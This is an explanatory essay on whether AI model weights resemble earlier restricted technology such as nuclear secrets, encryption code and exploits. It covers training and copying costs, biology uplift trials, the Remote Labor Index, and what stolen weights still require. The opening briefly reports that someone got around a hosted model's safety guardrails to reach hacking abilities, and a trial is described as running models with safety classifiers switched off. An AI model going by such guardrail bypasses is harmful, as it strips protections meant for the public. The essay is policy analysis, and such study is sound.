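# How AI model weights differ from the information and technology that governments restricted before

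## What is being compared, and when does a difference matter?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. They are stored as a large computer file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Governments have begun trying to control these files. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under US export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). By June 2026 the US government had also required a licence for foreign access to one company's models, reportedly because someone had found a way around the safety guardrails that exposed unrestricted hacking abilities. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July.

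People who argue about controls on AI model weights cite precedents such as nuclear secrecy, export controls on encryption, weapons instructions, and software exploits. Their conclusions depend heavily on which precedent they choose. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) points out that export controls have worked far less well on intangible goods, such as software and data, than on physical goods. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) holds that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are scarce inputs or stages that a controller can monitor or deny. Each of these positions rests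 on a view of what kind of thing weights are.

### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, and every connection has a strength, its weight. The unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum:

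y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number, which people usually count as a weight. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many such layers and converts the result into probabilities for the next piece of text. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Nobody writes these numbers by hand. At the start of training they are random. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the error L in its output, and uses an algorithm to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces it:

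new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Over billions or trillions of examples the steps add up to a network that can write code or translate Finnish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad abilities and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result, partly through fine-tuning: further, cheaper training that changes the behaviour of an existing model. Developers use it, among other things, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model's weights is its training compute, and for a leading model the whole effort costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

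Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training method, but not the individual weights, and they cannot read the weights file as they would read a manual. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accordingly treats weights and research ideas as two separate kinds of sensitive information. One engineer can tell another an algorithmic insight, an idea that makes models better or cheaper to train, in a conversation, but cannot pass on a file of several hundred billion numbers that way.

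Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the computer carries out the multiplications without changing the weights. Inference also needs hardware, though far less for a single answer than training needs for the whole model. Some downloadable models require specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Inference on hard problems now needs more hardware than it once did, because developers train models to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

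### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it only by sending requests. Bengio and colleagues set out a finer scale, which starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all. The next levels are models that people can use through an app, models that other programs can query, and models that customers can fine-tune while the provider keeps the weights. At the level after that, the public can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. At the last level, developers also publish the training data and code, and they place no restrictions on use.

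The step on this scale that matters for control is letting people download the model. A provider that hosts a model can log requests, filter the answers, repair a fault for every user at once, or close an account. It loses those powers over any copy that runs on someone else's machine. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Licence terms do little to restore control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence expressly forbade.

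An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so users can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Unlike published source code, which largely shows how a program is made, published weights do not show how the model was made.

Outsiders can also get the weights of a hosted model by stealing them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Theft and public release both give outsiders a copy of the weights, but public release gives copies to more people. For that reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* says that publicly releasing a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

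### Five kinds of restricted thing

Nuclear secrecy alone covers physical principles, engineering drawings and the operation of enrichment plants, and export control covers even more. It helps to group the things governments restricted according to what a person has after getting past the restriction.

- Ideas and facts of nature, such as the principle of the hydrogen bomb. When the physicist Hans Bethe wrote about that bomb for *Scientific American* in 1950, the US Atomic Energy Commission insisted on the destruction of several thousand copies, according to a book review in the journal Inference (2021).
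- Designs and data, such as weapon drawings or the genetic sequences of pathogens. The holder has specifications and must still make the thing.
- Human-readable source code, such as encryption programs, whose spread the United States tried to limit through export controls, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records. A programmer can study the code to learn the method and can also turn it into a running program.
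- Working software, such as an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into a computer. It runs as it stands, for as long as the flaw remains open.
- Physical goods, such as enriched uranium. Nobody can copy a kilogram of it; a second kilogram takes as much enrichment as the one before.

Model weights don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A weight file is as easy to copy as a software exploit, but producing it takes an industrial plant, which makes it more like uranium. The file is also information, although a person who reads it learns almost nothing.

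### The test of relevance

Any two things differ in countless ways, so a long list of differences proves little by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. If a source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, then T plausibly has Q too. In debates about weights, S is something governments restricted earlier, T is the weights of a powerful model, and Q is the success or failure of the restriction.

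Some similarities and differences have no bearing on an analogy's conclusion, so counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not measure the argument's strength. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy fails when the two cases differ in something essential, but what counts as essential changes with the conclusion. Paul Bartha's later account deals with this by requiring the arguer to explain how the known features of the source case are connected to its outcome before a critic can ask whether the target lacks something on which that connection depends. Bartha calls such a gap a critical disanalogy.

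Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to examine the contents. English judges later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although a lift has little in common with a bottle. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew of its defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* concludes that an analogy depends on whether the justification for the earlier decision also applies to the later case.

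Applied to weights, the test is this: **a difference matters only if it changes the reason why an earlier restriction held or failed.**

One claimed difference is that model weights can perform tasks, while a weapon drawing only describes a weapon. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed Manhattan Project information to the Soviet Union, and the reviewer in Inference believes the information needed to build a nuclear weapon has been in circulation for a long time. Yet few countries have built one. The historian Alex Wellerstein explained in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) that written information is rarely enough, because someone has to turn it into practical skill and combine it with a huge material infrastructure. That requirement limited the damage from leaks, but it largely doesn't apply to weights. A person who obtains the file needs computers and some competence in running them, and then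 has a functioning model. This difference therefore matters, and the limited damage from leaked bomb designs is poor evidence that leaked weights would be harmless.

This difference matters only in part, because a model that gives advice on growing a pathogen has not grown one, and its user may still lack a laboratory or the manual skill. The difference disappears when weights are compared with computer viruses, Wellerstein's own example of written information that needs no translation, since a virus's code "is the final technology". Exploits already do work when they are run, so weights are not new in this respect.

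*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists ownership among the differences those works stress: private industry dominates AI, whereas the state controlled early nuclear technology. This difference does not undermine the control of enriched uranium as a precedent. Wellerstein, quoted in Inference, explains that this control worked, as far as it did, because making bomb material takes large facilities, so whoever controls enrichment controls the spread of the bomb even where secrecy is patchy. This is true whoever owns the plant. Private ownership also did not put nuclear information out of the state's reach. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company unconnected to the Atomic Energy Commission, applied for three patents on fusion and learned that the government considered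 the work classified. State ownership probably made control easier to set up, and it may matter a good deal to other arguments, such as those about how quickly a government learns what a laboratory has built.

The test is only as reliable as the account of the earlier case. Historians disagree about why restrictions succeeded, and several causes usually acted together. Wellerstein, for example, regards the control of nuclear weapons as more a political problem than a technical one. Restrictions can also succeed partially. Defenders of nuclear secrecy can say that it gave diplomacy more time even if it stopped nobody, an argument that Wellerstein finds hard to prove but not unreasonable. A difference may therefore matter under one account of the history but not under another. Even when a difference matters, the precedent can still be useful, since, as Hatz argues, a policy that would fail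 for AI can be instructive because it would fail.

### The claimed differences

Seven claims recur in arguments that weights are a new kind of thing. Each claim distinguishes weights from only some kinds of precedent, and often makes them look more like other kinds.

- Weights do work rather than convey knowledge. The contrast is with ideas, and with designs and data.
- Weights cost a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy. This separates them from ideas and most software, which one person or a small team can often produce, and from physical goods, which are expensive to duplicate.
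- Nobody can work out a model's weights by thinking. The target is ideas and facts of nature, which a second scientist can discover independently.
- Training depends on scarce computing power, which a government can watch. Here weights part company with ideas, designs, source code and exploits and resemble uranium. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) weakens the resemblance: it puts the physical and computational barriers to AI development well below those to nuclear weapons.
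- Released weights can become more dangerous, as users fine-tune them and find new ways to apply them. Proponents contrast this with physical goods and with exploits, which lose their value once someone repairs the flaw.
- A provider can withdraw access to a hosted model. No one can withdraw an idea, a drawing or a piece of source code from people who have already seen it.
- One set of weights serves almost every purpose, unlike weapon designs, exploits and highly enriched uranium. Encryption, which also protects ordinary commerce, fits this contrast badly.

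## Are weights a form of knowledge, or a tool that does the work?

The argument for calling weights a tool rather than knowledge is that people can use them without knowing how the model produces its results. Someone who obtains a secret weapon design must first understand it, then learn the necessary skills it leaves out, gather materials and equipment, and build the weapon, probably after several failures. With a model's weights, a person can load the file onto suitable hardware, type a request and get a result.

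The number of steps the weights save depends on the task, and it differs a good deal between repairing software and growing a virus.

### From a request to a finished task

A weight file does nothing on its own. To turn it into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, someone wraps it in an ordinary program called a scaffold. The scaffold feeds text to the model and acts on the text that comes out. Suppose the owner of an online shop types a request to fix a checkout page that charges sales tax twice.

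The scaffold joins her request to some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as commands for reading a file, changing it or running a program. It then runs the model on all this text, picks a next piece from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. After some dozens of rounds the new text may form a command to list the shop's files. The scaffold executes that command and pastes the list into the text, where it becomes part of the model's next input. In symbols:

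aₜ ~ p_w( · | cₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

Here cₜ is all the text so far, w is the weights, and aₜ is the command the model generates. E is the computer that executes the command, and oₜ is the result, such as a file or an error message. The plus signs join texts end to end. The loop runs until the model generates a message that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

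In the shop, the model might open the file that computes the tax, change a line, run the tests, get an error and revise the change in response. The owner gave it a one-sentence instruction. She does not need to know which programming language the shop uses, but she must provide access to the files and some way to tell whether the repair is sound. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights would need those things too, as well as the hardware to run the model.

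Software suits this loop because a failed test returns text within seconds and it is easy to try again. With cells in a dish, a mistake may take days to show, and a person has to look at the dish to see it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, once tried to measure how far people could get with documents and no experience. It was concerned about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to build a nuclear bomb. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, describes how the laboratory started in May 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and agreed to work on the problem half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer whose thesis was on liquid helium, joined them full-time in March 1965. None of them had designed a weapon, and Selden could not remember having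 heard of implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb.

They could use any unclassified publication but could have no contact with secrets. When they wanted a computation or an experiment, they wrote to a committee of senior staff, who played the part of a real programme's support groups and answered in writing. This was slow. The three spent a lot of time wording their requests and at first held some back, because they did not want to look foolish.

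The designers had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one in September 1966. The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen a plutonium implosion bomb over a simpler type, partly because they found the problem more appealing, and they wrote afterwards that they could have finished the simpler one much sooner. They thought their device was credible even without a test. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed it had doubts. The laboratory's computer programs gave different results from some of the team's figures, and the reviewers called the team's confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Censors have removed Frank's main conclusions from the public text.

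The experiment shows that three able people with a good library can get a long way towards designing a bomb, but it doesn't prove that secrecy about bomb design is futile. Unlike the wartime scientists, the three knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published physics. The laboratory also wanted to keep manufacture and procurement out of the experiment, so it told them to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape". They only had to produce a design on paper, and nobody had to obtain or cast plutonium. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether they could have made a bomb.

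### Tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of the difficulty of making nuclear weapons lies in tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to pass on in writing. A later version of the essay, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but don't learn from a textbook. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can share it in a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge mostly passes from person to person, and it can be lost if nobody practises it. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore concluded that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons.

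They had three kinds of evidence. One was the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later his technical staff was about 3,000, and many of them were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

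MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. Designers spoke of judgement, and said it took five years to make a newcomer useful and perhaps ten to train one fully. One tried to write all of this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up.

The rest of their evidence came from attempts to copy the bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, but its programme took five years and ended with a different design. Even Livermore, which had access to the Los Alamos data, failed in its first two tests in 1953, although it had deliberately tried something new.

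MacKenzie acknowledges in the book that none of this is conclusive. Many of the designers opposed a ban on tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement that only testing could train. The Soviet and British programmes spent part of their time producing plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests of the later nuclear states all seem to have succeeded, which is harder to explain if the crucial skill belongs to a few people elsewhere. Some of what looked like tacit skill may have been written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that the physicists had not read.

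Dennis takes a more moderate view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. He argues that a state without the tacit knowledge can still succeed, but it will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer. He adds that equipment can replace some skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, whereas laboratories now buy a machine to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi had also considered such "black boxes". They argued that buying specialised equipment makes the work easier but does not remove the need for skill, and cited Iraq, which bought a great deal of such equipment abroad before 1991.

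Weights do not fit the division that MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on, between knowledge that people can write down, which moves in files, and tacit knowledge, which moves with the people who have it. *Knowing Machines* calls tacit knowledge a major barrier to artificial intelligence, which made sense when programmers tried to write expertise down as explicit rules. Training instead adjusts the weights against examples of finished work, so a model can acquire habits that no programmer ever formulated, and the result is still a file that anyone can copy. Much of what a good programmer does by feel now exists in this form. Training has much less to work with when a skill leaves little trace in text, images or recorded actions, such as the touch of someone who handles living cells every day.

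### Uplift in the laboratory

People have tested this most carefully in biology. They measure uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with a tool than with what they could otherwise use.

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written questions. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, scored within 1.2 percentage points of its leading closed model on biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. But a written test of tacit knowledge can measure only the part that experts can describe.

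Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind that gene therapists use, and measuring RNA. Everyone first took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but staff taught no laboratory methods. Participants had to find these themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant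 ones. The AI group could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a small harm as well as a substantial benefit. Of the 22 steps in the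 work, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the group without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters surveyed before the results came in predicted 12% and 27%, which were still far too high. They included the 30 superforecasters and 47 biosecurity and virology experts described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial was also easier than real life in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory from the start.

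The fact that models can't do physical lab work doesn't fully explain the weak result. Cell culture, which relies heavily on manual technique and visual judgement, showed the clearest gain. DNA assembly went badly partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid those errors without anyone becoming more skilful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

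In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks to do on a computer, with no laboratory work. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three. Accuracy on these tasks and success at a bench are different measures, so the ratio of 4.16 to 1.4 is meaningless, but AI clearly helped far more on the computer than at the bench.

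Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices who used them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights are simply a store of information, because a document is useful only when someone reads it.

Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those results are a reason for caution, but failing to rule out an effect is weaker evidence than observing one.

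### Work that happens on a computer

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do jobs from start to finish. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. They gave agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its hosted model Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, scored 41.3%, while two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

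This is the strongest evidence that weights can do the work. The agent gets the project and delivers a finished product, so the client's understanding doesn't affect the score. But more than half of the results fell short of the professional's. Somebody had to judge which ones, and a client with no skill in the field may not be able to. The score is also for the whole system, including its scaffold and generous computing power, so someone who copied only the weights might do worse.

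The gap between 41.3% and the laboratory's 5.2% is weak evidence that weights replace digital skill but not physical skill, because the two results are about a year apart. Only a couple of months after Hong and colleagues' volunteers finished their laboratory work, the best agent was still failing at nearly all of the freelance projects too. Part of the apparent gap reflects a year of progress, and a new laboratory trial with current models might well narrow it. The comparison between the two biology studies is better evidence because both measured how much help novices got, and it does show more help with computer work than with laboratory work.

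The difference is also likely to last for some time because laboratory work depends more on people. An agent that works on software can try, fail and try again without human help. In a laboratory, someone has to obtain the materials, move the liquids and notice that a dish looks cloudy. A model can usefully plan the work and help when it goes wrong. Machines may take over more of the hands-on work, as they did with the polymerase chain reaction, and Hong and colleagues mention laboratory automation as one thing that could make their results out of date.

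A model could do only a small part of the work of building a nuclear weapon. One that did everything the three Livermore physicists did would have saved a state seeking the bomb about three person-years, but the state would still have needed reactors, plutonium and several thousand staff. The modest damage from leaked bomb designs is therefore a fair guide to what a model could add to a bomb programme, at least while factories need people to build and run them. It is a poor guide to what a model could add to fraud or computer intrusion, where the whole job can run on a computer.

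### Weights also store knowledge

One could object that weights contain a lot of knowledge. People use models to look things up, as participants in the laboratory trial did to get step-by-step instructions for cell culture. A model that runs on a private machine can answer questions without an internet connection. If a model can explain how to do something dangerous, a leak of its weights is partly a leak of information, and the old arguments about information apply to that part.

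The objection is correct, and it rules out the strong claim that weights are only a tool. But a weight file still differs from a document, because the knowledge comes out only when someone runs the model, as an answer to a particular person. The user can ask a follow-up question or send a photograph of the dish, as 60% of the AI group did. This is more like an apprenticeship than like reading, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought tacit skill spreads through apprenticeship.

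In 2025, though, the models were not very good teachers. People who used them more did not succeed more often at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Some of this may reflect how novices ask questions, because a beginner often can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete.

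The two roles matter for restrictions because they have different substitutes. Someone denied a model's knowledge can turn to textbooks and videos, which served the internet group almost as well, but replacing the work it does means finding another model, hiring a skilled person or spending years becoming one. Withholding weights therefore probably withholds more from a user who wants a job done than from one who wants an explanation.

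### Files that already worked

Another objection is that governments and companies tried to suppress files that perform tasks, such as exploits, long before anyone worried about weights. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a small program that removes the encryption from DVDs, and its users did not need to understand the cipher. In 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed posted files for a mostly plastic pistol that a 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, and American courts have since disagreed over whether such files count as speech.

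| File | What it does when run | What the user must add |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb drawing | Nothing | Understanding, skill, materials, a factory |
| Gun-printing file | Directs a printer to make the parts of one design | Printer, plastic, assembly, ammunition |
| DVD decryption program | Unlocks discs that use one kind of encryption | Computer and disc |
| Exploit | Gets into systems with one particular flaw | A vulnerable target, usually further tools |
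| Model weights | Produce text, code or commands for whatever task the user describes | Hardware, scaffold, access, some checking |

Files like DeCSS also worked for people who didn't understand them, so that property isn't new to weights. Weights differ in how much they can do. A skilled programmer wrote DeCSS to do one job, and when the manufacturer changed the copy protection, someone skilled had to write another program. A capable model running as an agent can often write that new program itself, after reading the error message from the first attempt.

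Attempts to suppress DeCSS largely failed because the program was small, easy to copy and immediately useful to people with no expertise. Weights are much larger files, but they are also easy to copy and can be used immediately without expertise, so there is little reason to expect a long delay between a leak and its use by anyone who has the hardware. The harm from DeCSS was limited because the program could only unlock discs. Weights can be used for many tasks, so the harm from a leak may not be limited in the same way. For a model that helps with laboratory work, a gun-printing file is a closer comparison, because in both cases the file does its part immediately but the user still has to make something that functions.

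## How much does it cost to create weights, and how much to copy them?

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars creating the weights of a leading model, but anyone with full access to the finished file can copy it in an afternoon. Most things that governments restricted earlier for security reasons were not both expensive to create and easy to copy. Enriched uranium is expensive to duplicate, and someone who copies a weapon drawing still has to do the expensive work of building the weapon.

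### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 30 trillion tokens, the short pieces that language models divide text into (four tokens make about three words). The model uses only 50 billion of its weights on any one token, because its design sends each token through only a few parts of the network.

During training, each active weight takes part in about six operations per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into calculating the output. The other four go into working out how the weights should change. This gives:

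training compute = 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰ active weights) × (3 × 10¹³ tokens) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.25 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds = 6.25 million chip-hours

6.25 million chip-hours × $2 = $12.5 million

With 10,000 chips, the run would last about 26 days.

Now for the copy. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, the transfer takes:

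8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The file also fits on a portable drive. If the drive costs $100, the training run costs 125,000 times as much as the copy.

The $12.5 million estimate depends on how well the developer uses its chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same calculation for real companies. The Nvidia H800 chip can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15% to 35% of the theoretical speed in the main part of training and pay $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. On those assumptions, the training run in the example would cost between about $11 million and $51 million, while copying the file would still take 2.2 hours.

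### The cost beyond the final run

The $12.5 million covers one successful training run and excludes salaries. Before that run, a developer also pays for small experiments, failed runs, artificial training data and models it never releases. Afterwards, it usually pays for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them.

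Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's research computing went into the final runs of the models it released. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. If the model in the example followed the same pattern, its developer would have spent between $55 million and $130 million on computing. This estimate is rough because the shares cover about a year of a company's work rather than a single model, and they come from only three companies.

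People often confuse the cost of a training run with the total cost of creating a model's weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, some argued that weights weren't worth protecting, because DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. The policy researcher Miles Brundage replied in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the total cost was certainly far higher than the cost of the training run.

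The largest models cost much more than the example. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 56 times the compute in the example and would cost about $700 million at the same prices. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and also puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so there may be more expensive runs that outsiders have not been able to estimate.

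Company-wide spending is higher still. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to reporting by The Information cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that sum includes the cost of serving customers.

A thief who copies the weights gets the model that this spending produced, but not the knowledge the developer gained along the way. The developer's staff learned from failed experiments what to try next, and the thief has neither the staff nor their notes. The thief avoids the cost of making this model but would still need a research programme to make its successor.

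### What a bomb drawing was worth

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Only about 3,000 were technical staff at Los Alamos. Most of the others built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Judging by headcount, a crude measure of cost, Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the results of a small part of the effort.

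The expensive part of a nuclear weapons programme was the fissile material, which nobody could copy. A thief had to carry it away, and the owner could discover the theft by weighing what was left. Weights are the expensive part of an AI model, but they are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the owner may never learn of the theft.

This matters under the test set out at the start because the earlier restriction also relied on controlling production. A government that lost a bomb drawing could still control enrichment. The same is broadly true of more recent espionage. US officials have concluded that China stole data on American military aircraft, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), but anyone who obtains an aircraft design must still build engines and train pilots. Someone who steals a developer's weights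 already has the finished product.

Films are closer to model weights in what they cost to make and copy. A studio may spend $200 million on a film that a pirate can copy in minutes, which is why studios fought hard against DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs. Their experience is a reasonable guide to how fast copies spread after a leak, but a poor guide to the harm, because a pirated film only costs the studio revenue.

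### What a copy still needs

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND names only two things that someone with stolen weights still needs: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the way the weights are arranged.

Running the model in the example requires enough memory for all 1 trillion weights, because each token uses only 50 billion of them but the next token may need different ones. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen chips could just hold the file, though in practice a user would use two servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the 16 chips cost $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year, which is around 2% of the cost of the final training run. Storing each weight in half a byte would let the model fit on one server but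 make it slightly worse.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks that people who worry about open weights underrate what it takes to run them. He argued this in 2026 in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. Some commentators feared that an open-weight equivalent would put those abilities in everyone's hands. Lambert replied that a working system also needs computing power and a good scaffold. The largest open-weight models then had around 1 trillion weights. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion and would need something like 100 H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and might still run slowly. He warned readers not to base policy on these numbers. He concluded that far fewer people can run such a model than can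 download it, though he accepted that many could still run it.

Lambert is right about individuals. A teenager with a laptop can't run a model of that size. But $10,000 a day is $70,000 a week, which a government, a large company or a successful criminal gang can afford. A gang that wants to break into one bank may need only a few days. The cost matters more to a state that wants millions of copies working at once, because it would need data centres to run them whether it stole the weights or trained them.

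The cost of running models at a fixed level of performance is also falling, by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the level, Epoch AI found. Someone who holds one particular model's weights will save less, because part of the fall comes from newer, smaller models that do the same work. The holder benefits only from cheaper chips and better software.

Downloading a model is therefore not the same as having its capability, as Lambert says. The downloader still has to rent or buy equipment, but that equipment is already on the market, so they don't have to build an industry to produce it.

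### Why the size of the file helps the defender

The cost of training sets a rough limit on what a theft is worth to a rival that could train its own model. Brundage notes that the Stuxnet attack, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost around $1 billion. He expects single training runs to cost more than that before long, and thinks defenders should aim to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them. This wouldn't deter a criminal group that could never train the model itself, and a state might pay more than training would cost if the theft saved it a year.

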